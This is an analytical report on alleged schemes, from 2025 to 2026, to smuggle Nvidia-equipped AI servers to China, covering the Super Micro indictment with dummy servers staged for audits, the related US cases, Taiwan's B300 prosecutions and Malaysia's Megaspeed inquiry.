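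The rush in the spring of 2025 was probably a response to a worldwide licensing rule that the Biden administration issued in January, in its last week, and the Trump administration later abandoned. (Gerut misattributes the rule to the Trump administration.) Companies expected the rule to apply from the middle of May until they learned that the government would not enforce it. Liaw allegedly texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later he told the executive that Super Micro could ship 512 B200 chips by February, enough for 64 eight-chip servers.

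The new rule would have required a licence even for the sale to Company-1. A group that relied on licence-free sales to South-East Asia had good reason to ship as much as possible before the deadline.

On those figures, roughly $170 million worth of servers went to China each week in that period, about seven times the average weekly value of Company-1's purchases over the two years, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate from those weeks.

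The texts about the deadline are weaker evidence against Liaw than they first appear, because many legitimate customers also wanted their orders before 13 May, and a sales executive would have rushed those orders in much the same words. To convict him, prosecutors need to show that he knew the servers would be sent on to China. They say that the defendants, Company-1's executives and the brokers used encrypted apps to discuss where in China the servers should go, but the announcement doesn't specify which of those messages Liaw wrote or read.

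Two other exchanges bear on what Liaw knew. In March 2025 the Company-1 executive sent him a news article about people accused of routing Nvidia chips to China, adding, "I'm very concerned Wally." Singapore had charged three men a few days or weeks earlier, so the article may well have been about them. That August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of further arrests, probably the ones in California, and Liaw allegedly replied with sobbing-face emojis. According to the indictment, he kept working with Chang and Sun after both exchanges. An innocent salesman might also have been upset by such news, but he would have had less reason to expect it from a server broker.

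### The company's own audits

Super Micro's compliance staff began an audit of Company-1 in late 2024. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor who worked for Super Micro to carry it out, in which case the group would not have needed props.

The company planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers had gone to China, and the group had to put something else in Company-1's warehouses. Sun allegedly estimated that the job would take about 100 people. His plan covered forklift operators, meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus to take workers to their hotel to rest.

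Gerut put the number of dummies in the hundreds, and the U.S. Attorney's Office put it in the thousands over the whole scheme. The higher figure fits better with a text Sun allegedly sent Liaw afterwards, saying the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days. His lawyers could point out that an executive who believed the audit was genuine would also have been pleased.

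The August audit is poor evidence of how convincing the dummies were, because they may not have had to deceive anyone at close range. According to the indictment, Super Micro's compliance employee was away from the site during the audit, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. Prosecutors have released photographs of dummies in one warehouse, but it is unclear who from Super Micro looked at them or whether anybody opened a box.

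An attentive auditor could have asked why 2,107 servers that Company-1 had supposedly bought to use were sitting in warehouses. AI servers lose value quickly as new models come out, so a genuine cloud company tries to install them and start earning money from them within weeks. An honest buyer might still have stored some because its data centre was late, but an auditor could then have asked to see the building site and the electricity contract. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 2,107 of them would need around 21 megawatts before cooling. The power company would know whether it had a customer that size, even if the lease was forged.

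The number of servers is also hard to reconcile with the sales. If 2,107 servers made up the whole $2.5 billion, each would have cost nearly $1.2 million, well above the usual price of an eight-chip server. Company-1 may have placed some of its orders after August, and the audit may have covered only certain models or dates. Super Micro's staff could have resolved this by comparing the count with their own invoices, but there is no public account of whether they tried.

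### The Commerce Department's visit

In December 2025 BIS sent an officer to inspect Company-1's servers, one of the limited number of end-use checks it can make each year. The group allegedly brought out some of the same dummy servers it had used in August.

Before the visit, Sun and a man prosecutors call Broker-1 unboxed dummies at a warehouse that Company-1 rented. They used a hair dryer to loosen and remove labels and serial number stickers, and put stickers on the dummies and the boxes. Then they repacked the dummies in Super Micro boxes.

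Surveillance cameras filmed them doing it. The U.S. Attorney's Office published stills in which white circles mark Sun and the broker among large cardboard boxes. It did not explain who owned the cameras or how agents got the recordings. If Company-1 or its landlord had installed the cameras for ordinary security, the group overlooked them despite taking great care with the stickers.

The footage is strong evidence because it records the preparation, and a jury would not have to trust an accomplice's memory. It is much stronger against Sun than against Liaw, whom prosecutors do not place in the warehouse. Prosecutors would need messages or testimony to connect Liaw to what happened there.

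During the inspection, Sun allegedly introduced himself to the BIS officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions. Sun did not work for Company-1, and the false identity would have helped explain why he was speaking for it.

It is not publicly known whether the officer believed any of this. Prosecutors describe the staging as an "attempt to pass" the inspection, which doesn't establish whether it worked. Liang (2026), in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, wrote that the schemes had deceived both federal authorities and Super Micro's compliance team. He may have been right, but he had an interest in saying so, because the company looks less careless if the schemes also deceived the government.

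### Why a moved label can pass a check of serial numbers

An inspector takes a list of serial numbers for the servers that Super Micro sold to the customer and looks for each one in the warehouse. If every number is there, the inspector reports that the servers are where the buyer promised they would be.

The inspector checks the serial number on a sticker, which will match the list even if someone has moved the sticker to another machine. Company-1 had received the real servers, so the group had access to their stickers before the servers left for China. Prosecutors have not said whether the stickers in the warehouse were originals or copies, but a copy with the right number would also match.

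The same method could explain why the dummies needed new labels in December. The August audit and the BIS visit may have covered different orders, in which case dummies left over from the summer would have had the wrong numbers.

A more detailed list would not have helped, because the group could have prepared 2,107 stickers as easily as 20, given enough people. Photographs of the labels or a video call would have had the same weakness as a visit. A better check has to test something the smugglers cannot keep once they have sent the server away.

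An inspector can open a server to check for Nvidia boards, although a determined group might put convincing boards inside the replicas. Switching the server on is a harder test to beat. A working server reports identity numbers stored in its electronics, which the inspector can compare with the manufacturer's build record. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips also hold a secret key that lets them prove their identity in a way a replica cannot imitate. Testing a running server takes time, a suitable power supply and somebody who knows what it should report.

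The inspector would need to switch on only a sample of the servers, but should choose it on the spot. Suppose the group had kept one real server for every nine dummies. An inspector who picked three machines at random would find all three real about once in a thousand visits. If the hosts picked the three, they could pass every inspection with only three real servers in the building.

Even this would only have shown that the servers were in the warehouse that day. Company-1 could have sent them to China the following week. For a buyer that claims to run a cloud business, months of electricity bills and customer traffic would be more informative than any single visit, because they are hard to fake without running real machines.

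### What first alerted the investigators

The U.S. Attorney's Office did not disclose what first raised suspicions of a diversion, and no confirmed public account exists. U.S. Attorney Jay Clayton praised his office, the FBI and the Commerce Department for identifying the scheme but did not explain how they did it.

BIS probably picked Company-1 for the December visit because somebody already had doubts about it. A grand jury returned the indictment on 17 March 2026, only about three months after the visit, and the earlier American cases took much longer. The investigation could still have started with the visit, if a BIS officer noticed something wrong with the boxes, or with "Michael", and asked for the warehouse recordings.

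The messages also suggest an earlier start. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun two days after the grand jury returned the indictment, so investigators must have obtained the texts it quotes from a source other than phones seized during the arrests, such as an earlier search, a cooperating participant or a company account. None of this shows which came first.

Super Micro's compliance staff had their own warning sign, a small customer whose orders grew very fast, and they responded by holding shipments and starting audits. There is no public evidence that they reported Company-1 to BIS, and Liang's description of the staff as victims suggests that the audits satisfied them.

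### Super Micro's response

Super Micro put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its contract with Sun. Liaw resigned from the board the day after his arrest, and the share price fell by a third. The company promoted its head of trade compliance, DeAnna Luna, to acting chief compliance officer. In April its independent directors opened an investigation, with help from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners.

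The results came out on 20 August 2026. The directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, that the company had sold controlled products to banned companies or people, or that its past accounts were unreliable. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reported that the company gave few details of the investigators' findings. The company did say it had dismissed or otherwise disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company rules.

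These findings are narrow. The one about "current" managers does not cover Liaw. The alleged scheme depended on selling to a company that was allowed to buy, so every allegation in the indictment could be true without Super Micro having sold to a banned customer. The investigators examined only the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers who had bought restricted products. The disciplinary action suggests that more than three people behaved badly, though breaking company policy is very different from smuggling.

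In 2024, after the accounting firm EY resigned as Super Micro's auditor, a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade the controls. According to the prosecutors' timeline, the sales to Company-1 were under way at the time. A sample of 11 could easily have missed one customer, and reviewers who looked only at paperwork would have seen Company-1 named as the end user.

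In 2006, Super Micro had pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai and paid a $150,000 fine. Prosecutors did not charge any of the founders. The company set up an export control programme during that investigation, and regulators could reasonably have expected it to recognise the same pattern twenty years later.

The government is still looking into Super Micro's records. A federal grand jury in New York has subpoenaed documents about Liaw and the others, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has asked for documents about customers, including Company-1. A week after the indictment, prosecutors announced a separate case over Super Micro servers, as CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reported. In July, Taiwanese authorities detained four of the company's employees for questioning. As of October 2026, prosecutors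 had not charged Super Micro itself in the New York case.

### Sun's plea and Liaw's trial

The most serious count in the indictment charges each man with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. The men are also charged with conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States, each punishable by up to five years in prison. The fraud charge covers obstructing a government agency's work by deceit, which closely fits staging a warehouse for a BIS officer.

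Prosecutors had charged individual shipments in the Florida case, but they did not do so here. A jury could therefore convict Liaw of joining the conspiracies without deciding how many servers reached China, and the $2.5 billion and $510 million figures might remain unproven even after a guilty verdict.

Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty at first. Judge Edgardo Ramos scheduled the trial for 2 November 2026, and Liaw was released on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*.

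At a hearing on 10 June, Liaw's lawyer disclosed the grand jury subpoena to Super Micro and argued that the company's response could produce documents that would help the defence. The court postponed the trial to March 2027, as Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. There is no confirmed report of a later change.

Sun changed his plea to guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors. According to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, he admitted four counts, including conspiracy to break the export controls. The March indictment charged him with only three counts, so prosecutors must have added at least one. His plea is the first admission by any of the defendants that the group diverted servers to China. It doesn't prove Liaw's role, and the public reports don't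 show whether Sun accepted the government's figures.

Sun's sentencing is on 8 September 2027, according to UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. The eleven-month wait may mean that he has agreed to testify, because judges often sentence a cooperating defendant after the trial of the people he gives evidence against. Too little of his deal is public to confirm that. If he testifies, he could tell the jury whether Liaw knew what was in the boxes when Liaw called the August audit spectacular. Liaw's lawyers would answer that Sun has a strong reason to please prosecutors, who will comment on his sentence.

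Chang, a citizen of Taiwan, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges and had still not appeared in court when Sun pleaded guilty. The allegations about the "friendly" auditor and the false leases mainly concern Chang, so a trial of Liaw alone may test them only partly.

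## March to October 2026: a refused order, a Malaysian route and indictments in Taiwan

On 25 March 2026, six days after prosecutors unsealed the Liaw indictment, the Justice Department announced charges against three men accused of trying to buy servers for China from suppliers who refused to complete the sale. Prosecutors in Taiwan then charged nine people, including employees of Nvidia and Super Micro who allegedly helped a buyer get past their companies' checks. In October, US federal agents arrested a California dealer who allegedly sent more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

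### The order for 750 servers

Stanley Yi Zheng lived in Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly in New York state and Tommy Shad English in Atlanta. The US Department of Justice alleges in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* that they began working together in May 2023. English ran a computer equipment distributor and Kelly ran a consultancy. Zheng's company supposedly sold fitness electronics, according to CRN's report on the complaint.

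In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers from a Californian company for about $170 million, in the name of a Thai firm. Six hundred of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certification that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

The announcement does not name the chip or the supplier. In the complaint, CRN found a purchase order dated 29 December 2023 for 232 servers at a total of $61,788,560. The model number matches a Super Micro server built for eight chips. The price works out to $266,330 per server, which is plausible for one with eight H100s. At that price, the 600 restricted servers would have cost about $160 million, leaving $10 million for the other 150. The 232 servers were therefore probably one instalment of the larger order.

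In April 2024 English tried again in the name of a second Thai company. The US Department of Justice describes this order as 500 servers, and CRN as 500 H100 chips, which would fill only about 63 servers. Tom's Hardware's *Three individuals charged with attempting to break US sanctions on AI chips* reported that the men had sought more than 1,000 servers worth over $170 million. Those figures seem to combine the number of servers in both orders with the price of the first alone.

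### The questions the buyers could not answer

In January 2024, while discussing an upcoming compliance review, English asked the supplier to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread. The supplier replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. A company spending $170 million would normally be included in emails about its order. The involvement of Zheng's company was suspicious, and it was also a legal problem under the 2023 rule on buyers with Chinese headquarters.

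In early February the chip maker, probably Nvidia according to CRN, tried to verify the end user in Thailand and could not. The supplier then put the order on hold and refunded the money. The details the chip maker asked for are not public, but a genuine buyer could have named the building where the hardware would be installed.

The group had faced such questions before. In June 2023 Kelly told English that "they" needed more details about his company, customers and revenue, and mentioned the website and quarterly reports of CDW, a large American reseller. English answered, "I fake these weeks ago." If he meant company documents, the fakes were good enough to place an order and pay a $20 million deposit, but they failed when someone tried to find the customer.

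### What the refusal proves

Nvidia told CRN that the complaint shows its "due diligence process works well" and that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us". The second statement agrees with the prosecutors' account, in which neither purchase went through, but one case is not enough to establish the first. The group that was caught had asked the supplier to copy in a Chinese company. A more careful group would have given the Thai firm a working email address and somebody to answer it. During the same year, according to the New York indictment, Super Micro was selling servers to a South-East Asian customer that sent them on to China. Judging the checks would require knowing how many such orders the companies approved.

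Refusing an order can also show the buyer what to hide, and this supplier had told English exactly what looked wrong. In March 2024, Kelly drafted a message to recruit new partners that mentioned customers in China, and Zheng replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." The next order came a few weeks later under a different Thai name. It also failed, but prosecutors have not explained why.

Refused orders are still valuable evidence, because the buyer hands over names, quantities and a signed statement before any goods have moved. That evidence can be hard to get from the seller, because in 2024 US export rules did not generally require a company to report an order it had turned down. A rejected buyer could therefore approach another seller that knew nothing about him. Kelly promised "millions of dollars in profits per order" in his draft. That may have been sales talk, or he may have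 succeeded with other sellers, but prosecutors have not announced any completed sale.

### How the order came to light

CRN and Lucas give different accounts of how the authorities were first alerted. CRN reported that BIS received an anonymous email in early 2024 alleging that English's company was trying to transship controlled goods to China. The email included screenshots of emails among English, Zheng and others. Lucas reported that Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off law enforcement. Both could be right if the anonymous sender worked for one of the suppliers, or if the companies also made their own reports. However, someone on the buyers' side could also have had the emails. CRN's account is the more specific of the two.

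The arrests came two years later. On 13 February 2026 border officers stopped Kelly at Newark airport as he returned from Rome and kept his laptop and phone. The phone held a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership", where the three men had discussed the scheme, including what the chips were worth in China. Zheng had assured Kelly that "no one can hold it as evidence". Prosecutors could use the emails to the supplier to show that the end user was doubtful, and the messages to show what the men had said to each other about the real destination. They obtained the criminal complaints five weeks after the stop.

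English wrote in the messages that he wanted a written assurance that "nothing illegally is going on", and he worried about losing his partnership with the supplier. A jury could take this as a sign that he did not intend to break the law, although his remark about faking documents suggests that he did. Kelly's draft called China "a banned country for distribution", which makes it hard for him to claim he had never heard of the restriction.

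All three men were in custody in late March 2026, according to CRN, and the government had asked a court to hold Zheng without bail until trial. The charges were then at the complaint stage, and the allegations were unproven.

### Earthmade Computer and the 27 servers

Agents arrested Greg Lui on 1 October 2026, two days after a grand jury indicted him. He owns Earthmade Computer, a dealer in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) valued the smuggled servers at more than $300 million, nearly twice the value of what Hsu's company in Houston bought or tried to buy. The alleged scheme ran from 2023 to 2024, and the chips included A100s and H100s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. Lui allegedly gave manufacturers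 false documents naming buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight forwarders there to send the servers to China.

Public reports of the indictment describe one order from purchase to final destination. In January 2024, Lui allegedly sent an American manufacturer a purchase order for 27 H100 servers. The Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* gives the total as about $7.614 million. That is $282,000 per server, close to the price in English's purchase order a few weeks earlier.

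A packing list shows that the servers went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. The conservative site RedState reported in *America Builds It, China Gets It* (2026) that the list also prohibited sending the chips to China without a licence. The Los Angeles Times does not mention that wording. If the list did include it, the wording would help prosecutors show that people who handled the shipment knew the rule.

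RedState reported that a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official two months later to say that all 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

The email is unusual evidence because someone involved in the shipment allegedly gave a Malaysian official the servers' destination after Malaysia in writing. Twenty months after the raids in Singapore, the government there still lacked full information on where the servers in its own case had gone after Malaysia. The sender's reason for disclosing the destination is not public. Malaysia did not require a permit for onward shipments until July 2025, so the sender may have been answering a routine customs or tax question and seen nothing to hide. It is also unclear what the official did with the information and how American investigators got the email. They could have found it in the sender's account without Malaysia's help.

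The email is better evidence of where the servers went than of what Lui knew. Prosecutors must show that he knew the real destination when he sent the servers, but he didn't write the email, and it came after they had left California. American courts normally admit a conspirator's statement against his partners only if he made it during the conspiracy and to advance it. Lui's lawyers could argue that telling an official where the servers went did nothing to advance a smuggling scheme.

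### The $176 million from Malaysia

Two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). The payments came from the country where the servers were supposedly going, so a bank that compared the payer's location with the declared destination would have found no mismatch. The warning sign was that shipping companies were paying for hundreds of AI servers. In the ALX case, by contrast, much of the money came directly from Hong Kong and mainland China, which contradicted the paperwork.

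The 27 servers account for only about 4% of that money. Prosecutors presumably have records of other orders, but the payments alone don't show what Earthmade delivered or where it ended up. The gap between $176 million and $300 million may come from sales in 2023, or from customers who paid by another route.

Roman Rozhavsky, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, said Lui had allegedly sold the servers to the Chinese government. That goes further than the published details of the 27 servers, which mention only a buyer in China. The tenders that Reuters found in 2024 show that Chinese state bodies bought such machines, but no public evidence connects those purchases to Earthmade.

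Prosecutors did not disclose what first led them to Lui. Rozhavsky thanked private-sector partners, so at least one company probably supplied records, though not necessarily the first tip. The server maker's name is not public either. Kovar noted that Earthmade's website offered many Super Micro servers and only one Dell server.

CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers* reports that Lui faces one count each of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money, with a combined maximum sentence of 50 years. He was due in court on the afternoon of his arrest. The Los Angeles Times could not reach him for comment and found no lawyer listed for him. The case has not yet gone to trial.

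### Flying Tiger's order in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip, a newer model than any in the American cases. According to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China and 56 never left Taiwan. The buyer was a Taiwanese server trader that Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* calls Flying Tiger Tech.

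Nvidia and Super Micro checked buyers of these servers more strictly than in an ordinary sale. The buyer had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers and promise not to resell the servers. For an order of eight or more, staff from both companies also had to inspect the site. The Taiwanese news site UDN describes in *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告* how the group allegedly passed each check.

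| Check | How the group allegedly passed it |
|---|---|
| Source of the money | Albatron, a Super Micro distributor, placed the order and advanced the funds |
| End-user statement | Flying Tiger's general manager declared that the firm would install the servers in Taiwan and not export them |
| Data-centre space | Flying Tiger presented a price quotation from the data-centre company Chief Telecom as a lease |
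| Site inspection | A Chief Telecom manager made it look as if Flying Tiger was really renting a server room there |

A senior Super Micro sales manager named Lin allegedly explained the review process to Flying Tiger in advance so it could prepare the right documents. He also contacted an Nvidia manager named Chang, who applied for Flying Tiger's allocation of servers.

The inspection took place on 10 September 2025, before Super Micro had delivered anything, so the group didn't need dummy servers and only had to convince the inspectors that the real ones would fit. Prosecutors say the rented area could not have supported 130 servers. At roughly 14 kilowatts each, they would have needed about 1.8 megawatts before cooling, which an inspector could have checked against the room's power supply.

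Chang was there and allegedly knew that the lease was only a quotation but let Nvidia's inspectors believe otherwise. Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* reports that prosecutors also accuse him of hiding that the buyer was short of money and that a mainland Chinese company was paying. He allegedly asked Nvidia to approve the sale before the review had finished.

In the Zheng case, the chip maker looked for the end user and found nobody, but Flying Tiger was a real company with a room it could show inspectors. If the Taiwanese indictment is right, it also had help from people who knew what the inspectors wanted to see.

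### The money and the routes

Flying Tiger's managers allegedly made about $21.2 million after paying for the 74 servers, or roughly $287,000 per server. That is more than Lui allegedly paid for an H100 server in 2024. The two accused Super Micro managers received bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000.

The second manager, Wang, joined late. He noticed in a Super Micro system that Albatron had servers available and worked out that Lin was selling to China, according to UDN's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴*. Instead of reporting it, he allegedly demanded a share of the servers to sell through a friend.

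The servers left Taiwan in several shipments in 2026.

| Date | Servers | Route | Result, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 16 | Directly to China | Reached China |
| 30 January | 26 | Through Indonesia | Reached China |
| February | 24 | Through Indonesia | Reached China |
| 11 April (departure from Japan) | 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong | Reached China |
| Before the May raids | 56 | To Japan, then China (planned) | Customs stopped the export |

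In February 2025, Flying Tiger's owner and general manager allegedly arranged to control a company in Japan, more than a year before the last group of servers was due to go there. The eight servers left Japan more than three weeks after American agents arrested Liaw, so the publicity around Super Micro did not end the trade.

### Customs officers and a drug inquiry

Taiwanese customs officers noticed something wrong with the 56 servers bound for Japan and demanded an export permit for strategic high-tech goods. Yu Chien-ping, who was handling the exports, allegedly applied for one with false documents he had made by pasting together pages from Super Micro's website. The case became public before the trade authority had ruled on the application.

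UDN has published two accounts of the discovery. One report attributes it to Yu's faked application. UDN's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億* credits the coast guard, which came across Yu's false export declarations while investigating drug smuggling. Neither account credits Nvidia or Super Micro with the discovery. The two may describe separate discoveries that investigators later connected.

Investigators made the first raids on 20 May and detained Yu, another trader and Flying Tiger's general manager. The raids were Taiwan's first crackdown on chip smuggling, according to Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026). Investigators then traced the servers back up the supply chain and, on 29 June, searched Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary, Albatron and Chief Telecom. Super Micro told AP that its cooperation had led to the arrests of its two former employees. This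 fits either version, because those arrests came in the later stage of the investigation.

### Why the charge is breach of trust

Prosecutors charged eight of the nine with breach of trust and forgery. They separately charged the ninth, a businessman named Ho, under Taiwan's securities law, along with Lin and Albatron's chief executive, Lu. The three are accused of taking nearly NT$40 million from Albatron through false invoices.

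As in Singapore, the main charges concern deception of the sellers rather than a breach of American export rules. But breach of trust in Taiwan mainly applies to people who betray an employer or client whose affairs they handle, so it suits a case against insiders. The offence also requires harm to the employer, which the defence may dispute because Nvidia and Super Micro sold 130 expensive servers.

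Prosecutors answer that the companies' reputations and share prices suffered, and that customs began inspecting all their exports of such products, which delayed deliveries and exposed the companies to penalties from customers. The share-price claim looks open to challenge in Super Micro's case, since its stock had already fallen by a third after Liaw's arrest in March. The delays and penalties should be easier to document.

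UDN lists no charges under Taiwan's trade law, although customs had demanded a permit for the last shipment. The reports do not explain the absence of such charges.

Prosecutors asked for the maximum five years in prison for Chang, Lin, Wang and the trader who was Wang's friend. They sought three years for Flying Tiger's general manager and the Chief Telecom manager, and eighteen months for Yu. They recommended leniency for Lu, who they say has confessed and cooperated. A court must still decide whether each defendant is guilty. Flying Tiger's owner fled before the indictment, and Taiwanese authorities have issued a warrant for his arrest.

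## November 2026: Malaysia's inquiry and the server rack found in Shanghai

Malaysia appears in most of the earlier cases, usually as an alleged stop on the way to China. Malaysian police have been investigating since April 2025, but as of early December 2026 there is no confirmed public report that Malaysia has charged anyone.

Pressure on the Malaysian government rose in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, and attention turned to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. (The two Huangs are not related. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November.) Journalists then found a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips listed in Chinese loan documents, and the rack's maker traced it to a customer in Malaysia.

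### What Malaysian law prohibited

In March 2025, after Singapore disclosed that servers in its fraud case had gone to Malaysia, the Malaysian trade ministry began inquiries with local enforcement agencies and US authorities. It announced no finding that Malaysia was involved, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. The police opened an investigation in April under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's export control law.

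The Act requires a permit to export or transship anything on its list of strategic items. A "catch-all" section covers unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects that somebody will use them for weapons of mass destruction. In early 2025 the list did not include AI chips as a category. A trader in Kuala Lumpur could therefore apparently send loose H100s to an ordinary company in Shenzhen without breaking Malaysian law, as long as he declared them truthfully to customs. The shipment would still have broken American law, which Malaysia does not enforce.

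It is less certain whether the list covered complete servers. It also includes some powerful computers, based on an older measure of speed, and a server with eight H100s may have exceeded the limit. Malaysian ministers have not publicly relied on that provision and treat July 2025 as the start of the controls on AI chips.

On 14 July 2025 the ministry began requiring a permit to export, re-export or transship high-performance American AI chips. Under the ministry's reading of the Act, sending them on to China without a permit has been unlawful since then. It based the requirement on the Act's catch-all section while it considered adding the chips to the list. A defence lawyer could argue that a section about weapons programmes doesn't cover a sale to an ordinary cloud company.

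That weakness may explain why The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* claims that the government admitted it lacked specific laws against re-exporting chips. Taken literally, the claim conflicts with the ministry's account of the permit.

The permit requirement's start date, 14 July 2025, could decide whether Malaysian prosecutors have a case. Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. Nobody has proved that Speedmatrix sent any of those chips to China. If it did so before the requirement began, prosecutors might have to rely on a false customs declaration or the older rule on computers.

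### The ministers' statements about Speedmatrix

Over five days in November 2026, Malaysian officials gave four accounts of what they were investigating.

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Johari Abdul Ghani, trade minister | The ministry had not begun an investigation into Speedmatrix and had received no evidence that it had broken Malaysian law |
| 13 November | Trade ministry | The ministry was working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported chips that Speedmatrix brought into Malaysia |
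| 13 November | Anwar Ibrahim, prime minister | There was no indication so far that chips linked to Megaspeed had left Malaysia |
| 14 November | Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, home minister | Police had been investigating alleged chip diversion through Malaysia since April 2025 |

These accounts can all be true. The police are investigating whether Malaysia has served as a transit hub, and Saifuddin did not say whether Speedmatrix or Megaspeed was a suspect. Johari was answering a question about one company. Saifuddin said in The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) that Johari's ministry leads the task force, which also includes customs, the tax authority and the central bank. Johari therefore presumably knew about the police investigation.

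The ministry's position on Speedmatrix changed between 10 and 13 November. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reported the second statement as an investigation of the company, but the ministry described only a check on whether the chips had left and whether any re-exports were lawful. It cited no new evidence. Jensen Huang had resigned the day before, and Singapore had published an account of its own Megaspeed inquiry that same day, so public attention is the most likely reason for the change.

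Anwar's statement is hard to assess without knowing what officials had checked. A smuggler would not apply for a permit, so officials would expect to find no export records even if somebody had smuggled the chips out. They would need to compare Speedmatrix's import declarations with the chips in its racks. Saifuddin declined to say whether the police, after 19 months, had found evidence for the allegations.

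### The allegations against Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and became South-East Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Bloomberg calculated that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Malaysiakini reports $4.8 billion for June 2024 to February 2026. Both figures are nearly twice the value of what Company-1 allegedly bought from Super Micro.

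The authorities suspect that some of this hardware went to China. Megaspeed is separately alleged to have kept chips in South-East Asia and let Chinese companies use them over the internet. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated chips on behalf of Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to Lowyat.NET's *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*. The data centre's owner, YTL, called the allegations speculative and unsubstantiated.

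Until November 2026, US rules treated the two practices very differently, though press reports sometimes describe both as diverting chips to Chinese clients. BIS had told companies that selling computing time was not an export (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). If Speedmatrix owned its servers and rented them to Alibaba, the rental was probably lawful.

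If Speedmatrix bought the servers on Alibaba's behalf, however, the sales could have broken US law even if every server stayed in Johor. The 2023 licence requirement covers Chinese companies and their subsidiaries wherever they are, as BIS repeated in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The contracts and payments, which would show who paid for the servers and who controlled them, are not public.

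Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It also says Alice Huang left the company on 30 August 2025. She was a director for only part of 2023, and Megaspeed did not answer The Straits Times' question about what role she held after that.

### The inspections Megaspeed cites

In December 2025, Megaspeed responded to a Bloomberg report by saying that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had carried out "multiple on-site inspections and reviews" over the previous six months and had found no evidence of illicit chip transfers.

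The Malaysian ministry has since denied that its visits were an endorsement. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* quotes the ministry as saying that it "has never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that any visits were part of its regular monitoring of data centres. The Business Times asked which buildings officials had visited and what they had found, but had received no answer when it published.

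A visit would be useful evidence if inspectors had matched every chip Megaspeed imported to a working chip in a rack. If they saw only some of the machines, it would be weak evidence about the rest. According to the New York indictment, Commerce Department and company inspectors were looking at Company-1's dummy servers during roughly the same months, so a visit that found nothing wrong does not by itself prove that the chips were there. There is no public evidence that Megaspeed staged anything for its inspectors.

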